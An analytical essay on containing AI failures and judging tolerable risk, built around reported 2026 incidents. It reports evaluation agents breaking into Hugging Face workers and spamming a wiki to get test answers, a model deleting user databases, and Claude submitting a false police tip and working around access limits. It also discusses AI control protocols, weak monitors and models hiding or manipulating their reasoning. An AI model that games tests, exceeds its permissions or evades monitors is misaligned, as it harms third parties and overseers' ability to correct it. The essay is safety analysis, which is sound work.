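The agents were looking for answers to the test. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the compromised machines and found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. So people could undo much of the harm, but not the copying of private material.

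Hugging Face detected the intrusion early in the week after it began and published its account on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, eight days after the intrusion started, and the company connected the two events the next day.

But OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the hacking evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders took the service offline and made repairs. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

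The monitoring gave useful signals before the intrusion, but people decided to continue. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages, and that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. A pause on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, might well have prevented it.

OpenAI's most important containment change may be that it now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. It is also working on software that ends an evaluation if nobody answers the alert. Risky code now has to run in a stronger sandbox, with independent network limits around the sandbox and the whole cluster. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model that had driven most of the activity in the incident. It says its present monitoring would have alerted staff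 more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though this too is a judgment made in hindsight.

Stricter limits slow research. OpenAI (2026) said in its first statement that it was tightening its infrastructure controls "at the cost of research velocity". Anyone choosing such limits must weigh lost work against a harm that may never occur, which partly explains why the staff on call in June let the run continue.

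The investigation also found simple ways to lower the failure rate. No model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Agents were also more likely to join in when OpenAI let them work longer. Removing broken tasks and limiting the time spent on the others would probably have prevented many of the attempts without changing the model. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they run it.

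In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that giving models the standard instructions and software from its coding product also reduced their tendency to attack systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. However, the tests were modelled on one known incident, and this measure reduces the failure rate without limiting what happens in the remaining failures.

### Posts on a dormant wiki

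About seven weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI agents started posting on someone else's wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents were doing timed exercises in looking things up online and used the wiki to pass answers to one another.

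These agents should have had narrower permissions. They could write to outside sites, although looking something up mostly requires reading. A rate limit would also have helped. The agents posted from 24 May to 22 June, averaging nearly 600 posts a day. If OpenAI had limited them to a combined ten posts a day on any one outside site, the wiki would have received about 300 in total.

One of the wiki's volunteer moderators spotted the posts in June and began deleting them, before there was any visible sign that OpenAI had noticed. The agents responded by putting up backup pages. Visits from OpenAI's own network, apparently by a person, first appeared on 21 June, four weeks after the first post. The agents stopped editing the next day, which suggests that OpenAI could end the activity quickly once somebody there looked into it.

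The public learned of the episode only in September, when outside researchers published a reconstruction of the deleted pages. OpenAI explained that it had treated it as research into misalignment, not as a security incident. The Hugging Face intrusion went through the security process, and OpenAI disclosed it the day after making the connection. OpenAI has since promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, including cases that don't look like security incidents. Faster reporting helps contain the damage, because the owners of affected sites can block the agents or clean up only if they know what is happening.

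The direct harm was small, since the wiki was nearly unused and its edit history kept earlier versions of its pages. But the same lack of a limit on writing could have done much more damage on a busier site or one that kept no history.

### Deleted files

*OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss*, an entry in the OECD's public database of AI incidents, describes failures in ordinary use. Several developers reported that the model had deleted important files and entire databases without permission. The entry is a short, AI-generated summary of press coverage. It doesn't record what access the users had given the model, how soon they noticed the deletions or what anyone changed afterwards, so we can't tell from it which safeguard would have worked in a particular case.

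An agent can delete a production database only if it has the necessary access and no person has to confirm the deletion. The loss is lasting only if there is no recent copy out of the agent's reach. The entry describes the data loss as significant, which suggests that some of the users had no such copy.

Fast detection matters less here than in the other incidents, because a deletion can be over in seconds. Even a monitor that alerts someone within a minute may be too late. The useful limits are the ones in place before the agent acts. Even if a newer model such as GPT-6 Astra deletes things less often, a user without a backup could still lose everything in a single failure.

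### Forms on real websites

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page asked the public for information about the case, and Claude filled in and submitted the form.

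This was one of several cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token, or got round the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. It describes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that when Claude couldn't complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

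The Philadelphia case also lacked a limit on writing. Anthropic let the model act on live pages chosen at random, and no person or program checked what it was about to submit. The random choice made this riskier because nobody could have reviewed the forms in advance. Testing on copies of the pages would have given the same information about Claude's abilities with no risk to the police.

The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. They then found it in the records of their website, which had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. This safeguard limited the harm, but it belonged to the police, and Anthropic could not have known that it would work. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields empty. That also made the tip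 easy to doubt, and a more complete one might have reached a detective.

Anthropic has since restricted some kinds of internet access during testing, and says it is changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. The restriction is more dependable for tests than the training change, because it also covers actions that nobody has thought of. It is less suitable for a released product, since customers often want an agent that can fill in forms for them. A more practical limit for those customers is to let the agent fill in the form but have a person submit it.

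## Whether limiting the risk is enough

Containment, abstention and monitoring all take it for granted that a model will sometimes fail. The case for relying on them goes like this:

1. Nobody can show that training has removed a dangerous behaviour from a model.
2. People use models so heavily that some of the remaining failures will happen.
3. Limits on how often failures happen, and on what they can affect, can keep the harm tolerable.
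4. Safety should therefore rest on such limits as well as on training.

Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research defend a strong version of this view in *AI Control* (2023). They want developers to design safeguards that would work even if the model deliberately tried to defeat them. Pachocki, who works at an AI developer, comes close to this position. He writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations, so the ability to check alignment methods is "arguably even more important" than the methods themselves.

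### How well the premises hold up

There is good support for the claim that nobody can yet show that unpredictable behaviour has been removed from an AI, except for narrow behaviours that a simple filter can block. Better theory could change that, but Pachocki thinks it is unlikely to arrive soon without help from more powerful AI.

The remaining failures could be too rare ever to happen, so the claim that some will happen needs evidence. There is plenty of evidence for unauthorised actions, including the intrusion at Hugging Face and the posts on the German wiki, but very little for catastrophes. When Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, it found nothing worse than four break-ins. If the scan missed nothing and the transcripts were a fair sample of future use, the rule of three would put the rate of anything worse below one in 160 million transcripts. But the model probably had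 no opportunity to do anything worse in most of them, and future models will be more capable.

Limits can keep a harm tolerable if they put a ceiling on the loss, as a payment cap or a backup does. Without a ceiling, the risk is tolerable only if the probability of harm is tiny, and nobody can measure a probability that small. Most of the objections are about harms without a ceiling.

The conclusion recommends limits only "as well as" training, so it could still be right if limits were inadequate for some harms, because they would reduce others. Replacing training with limits would require much better evidence that the limits hold.

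### One failure may be too many

Some failures would leave nobody able to learn from them. Yudkowsky (2022), a co-founder of MIRI, argues in *AGI Ruin* that people must align the first dangerously powerful AI on the "first critical try", because a failure would kill everyone. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations*, also focuses on the highest-stakes version of the alignment problem. This version is hard because an AI's good behaviour must carry over from situations where people can safely observe its failures to situations where they can't.

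A low average rate of irreversible disasters is not very reassuring, because small risks add up over time. If the chance of such a disaster is 0.1% a year, the chance of one within 50 years is about 5%. At 1% a year, it is about 39%.

The best reply to this objection is that nobody can show that training reduces the chance of disaster to zero either, so giving up the limits would only make disaster more likely. Some limits also remove the opportunity for a particular harm altogether, since a model with no connection to a power grid can't switch the grid off. This is a good defence of limits, but it doesn't make the remaining risk acceptable. For harms that nobody can undo, the objection is an argument against building or releasing certain systems at all until the evidence is much better.

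### Failures that serve a goal

Testing produces a bound by treating failures as chance events. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of a model, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the company should expect an average of one a day, and the chance of more than ten in a day is about one in 100 million. But suppose instead that all the copies share a goal that leads them to misbehave under the same rare condition, which has a one-in-1,000 chance of arising each day. The average is still one failure a day, but all 1,000 copies fail together on about one day in 1,000 and none fail on the other days.

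A model with a goal might also wait until the safeguards are weak. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (posting as evhub, 2025) rates most current models as pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Pachocki expects that some agents will pursue their own objectives, and considers it crucial that future AIs keep human values whether or not they think people are watching. The Hot Mess study is some evidence that failures will be less coherent than this kind of planning, but it did not measure hidden goals.

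Greenblatt and colleagues propose testing safeguards against an opponent instead of relying on chance. In their experiments, GPT-4 solved programming problems and stood in for an untrusted model. The safeguards could use GPT-3.5, a weaker but trusted model, and a limited amount of human checking. One team designed the safeguards, and another worked out how GPT-4 could best get a deliberate flaw past them. The researchers then judged the safeguards by how well they held up against the best attacks found. Several did much better than simple baselines.

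Even a weak monitor can be useful against a plan with many steps. If it catches each bad step 20% of the time, independently, a plan that needs 30 of them has only about a one-in-800 chance of going unnoticed. If one step is enough to do the damage, the chance of missing it is 80%. Testing against an opponent is better than counting failures, but it only shows that the safeguards hold against attacks the testers could think of, and a more capable model may think of others.

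### Models that outgrow their limits

A limit that works for one model may not work for its successor. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated as a "critical" cybersecurity risk. Such a model is more likely than its predecessors to escape an environment that was secure enough to contain them.

Monitoring may be getting weaker at the same time. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before it acts. Developers avoid training this reasoning directly, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less dependable, for three reasons:

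- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise.
- They are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- They can do more without writing any reasoning down.

He doesn't think these problems are insurmountable, and hopes to combine the method with monitors that read the network's internal activity.

METR, which evaluates AI models and their risks, has been tracking how fast the models improve. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of their post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR's staff also studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. They estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3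 times, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

Safety arguments go out of date quickly. METR published one review of Anthropic's models 97 days after the date that Anthropic's assessment covered. If AI progress has doubled in speed, that delay equals more than six months at the earlier pace.

Developers could respond by retesting every safeguard whenever a model passed a set level of ability, and stopping if they could no longer show that the safeguards worked. Pachocki wants something like this, and writes that confidence in safety has to constrain scaling. Physical isolation should also stay effective for longer than a monitor that depends on understanding the model. Retesting is a sensible policy, but it works only if developers can measure the relevant abilities and are willing to stop. This objection seems the most serious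 of the four, because the replies to the others all assume limits that suit the current model.

### Getting used to failure

People who accept some failures may stop looking for the causes. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how engineers at NASA and its contractor kept finding damage to the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. The shuttles returned safely, so the engineers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. In 1986 a seal failed and seven people died. Vaughan calls this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. OpenAI's decision to carry on after its early warnings about agents exchanging messages looks uncomfortably similar.

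John Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, thinks disaster is more likely to come from people using early powerful AIs to work out how to align stronger ones, and the AIs producing work that looks right but isn't. Safeguards against deliberate sabotage would do little to prevent that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, similarly argues that Anthropic's goal looks achievable if safety mainly needs operational excellence, but that things look "rather grim for everyone" if the problems go well beyond this.

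The reply is that limits and training can help each other. When a monitor catches a failure, it also gives researchers an example to study. OpenAI, for instance, turned the misbehaviour of its long-running model into new tests. But this takes deliberate effort, because a company can just as easily block a failure without studying it. Safety engineers have a rule meant to prevent this kind of complacency.

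### What counts as tolerable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which regulators usually call making a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a mine accident, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would avert.

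Suppose a firm's agents destroy data ten times a year, at a cost of $5,000 each time. A backup system for $20,000 a year would prevent eight of these losses, worth $40,000, so the firm should clearly buy it. Preventing the last two would save another $10,000. If that costs $15,000, the firm should probably still pay, because the cost is not grossly higher than the benefit. If it costs $1 million, the firm can accept the remaining risk. The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to leave a risk alone, and the answer can change if a cheaper precaution becomes available.

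The requirement to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) applies only between two limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggests that a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for workers, or one in 10,000 for the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits. Below one in a million, it normally asks for no further action.

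The limits get stricter as the number of possible deaths rises. The same document suggests that an accident killing 50 or more people should have a yearly chance of no more than one in 5,000. If the limit falls in proportion to the number of deaths N, this works out at a yearly chance of 0.01/N. A Dutch guideline for hazardous plants is stricter, with a limit of 0.001/N², so that an accident ten times as deadly must be 100 times as rare. Nobody wrote these rules for AI, but extending them shows what they would demand:

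| Deaths | Limit of 0.01/N | Limit of 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | about 1 in 6 × 10²² |

No test could establish either figure in the last row. For a harm on that scale, a developer would have to show that the model lacks the ability or the access to cause it, and even that could hardly justify a figure as low as one in 800 billion.

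### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha explosion killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the case, and the regulator looks for flaws in it.

Here is a small one for an agent that pays a firm's invoices:

| Part | Content |
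|---|---|
| Main claim | A fault in the agent can't cost the firm more than $30,000. |
| Supporting claim | The agent can't pay out more than $10,000 a day. |
| Evidence | The bank enforces the cap, and it rejected every larger payment that testers tried. |
| Supporting claim | Staff will stop a faulty agent within three days. |
| Evidence | Staff check all payments every working morning, and they caught the fake errors planted in a drill. |
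| Assumptions | The agent can't change the bank's cap, and it can't lose the firm anything except the money it pays out. |

The supporting claims imply the main one, since three days at $10,000 a day is $30,000. A reviewer might notice that when Monday is a holiday, a fault that starts on Friday can run for four days and cost $40,000. The firm then has to arrange a check on holidays or raise the $30,000 figure. The main purpose of writing the argument down is to find such gaps before an accident.

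This case does not address whether the agent is well behaved. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists four kinds of argument that a developer of advanced AI could make: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that AI advisers people have reason to trust judge it safe. Most real cases will combine several of these.

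Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has much of the structure of a safety case. For misalignment in high-stakes settings, it defends eight claims, which include these:

| Question | Anthropic's answer |
|---|---|
| Do the models have strong covert capabilities? | unlikely |
| Are they severely misaligned in a pervasive way that nobody knows about? | very unlikely |
| If so, would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? | somewhat likely |
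| Would safeguards prevent one if the misalignment were known, or appeared only in some contexts? | likely |

"Very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" can describe very different levels of risk. Suppose the chance that a model is severely misaligned is 2%, and the chance that the safeguards would stop such a model is 60%. Then the chance that a model is severely misaligned and the safeguards would fail to stop it is 0.8%. If the two figures are instead 0.1% and 80%, that chance is 0.02%, or 40 times lower.

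Anthropic supports its judgment that hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" with four lines of evidence, including experience with earlier models and its own alignment assessment. Each line alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the conclusion depends on combining them. If they are independent and each cuts the odds of hidden misalignment threefold, together they cut the odds 81-fold, but the combined effect could be much smaller if they share a weakness, just as a common cause can defeat several safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than it believes.

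Anthropic assesses reversible and irreversible threats from internal use separately, which is good practice. But it concludes that safeguards are "likely" to prevent a catastrophe in both cases, even though irreversible threats call for more confidence.

### What outside reviewers concluded

Anthropic's estimate of the risk has risen. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by its models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low, citing the models' limited capabilities. In March 2026, METR (2026) accepted a similar conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6, but was concerned about evaluation awareness. By August, Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment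 from "very low" to "low" (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). It had also discovered an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological misuse, so a safeguard that a safety argument relies on can be missing for months before anyone notices.

In METR's assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker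 than the public evidence suggested.

Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. Their reasoning matters more than their verdict, because the argument that a model is unable to cause serious harm gets weaker as models become more capable, and METR doubts that the other arguments are ready to replace it.

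METR's second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November and covers the danger that AI takes over AI research and speeds it up beyond people's control. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had found that the same section of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion.

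Outsiders can't fully check these judgments. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that this is the wrong way to develop safety standards. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, says that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She doubts that anyone can confidently bound the risk even over a few months, because AI might suddenly begin to improve itself much faster. She wants outside investigators to produce and publish far more evidence before anyone tries to certify a safety case.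 If she is right, limits on particular harms can still be sound, but nobody can yet give a reliable figure for the overall risk.

Pachocki is also cautious, although he helps to lead one of the companies concerned. He believes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share minimum safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could then enforce. Kahn points out that this caution is in tension with the essay's strongest reason for training smarter models quickly, which is to defend against the dangers of other AIs. Pachocki says that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness, but he doesn't explain how to decide when going ahead is more dangerous than waiting.

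### Who pays for the remaining harm

Even a tolerable risk harms some people, and they may not have chosen to take it. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Under such a rule, OpenAI would presumably have had to compensate Hugging Face for the intrusion. A customer whose agent deletes the company database is less clearly a third party and might have to bear the loss. Congress has not passed this bill or either of the other two major proposals for regulating frontier AI.

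Liability gives developers a reason to prevent harm, but only up to what they can pay. A developer with $10 billion that caused $1 trillion of damage could cover 1% of it. No payment would make up for a harm that killed most of the people entitled to compensation.
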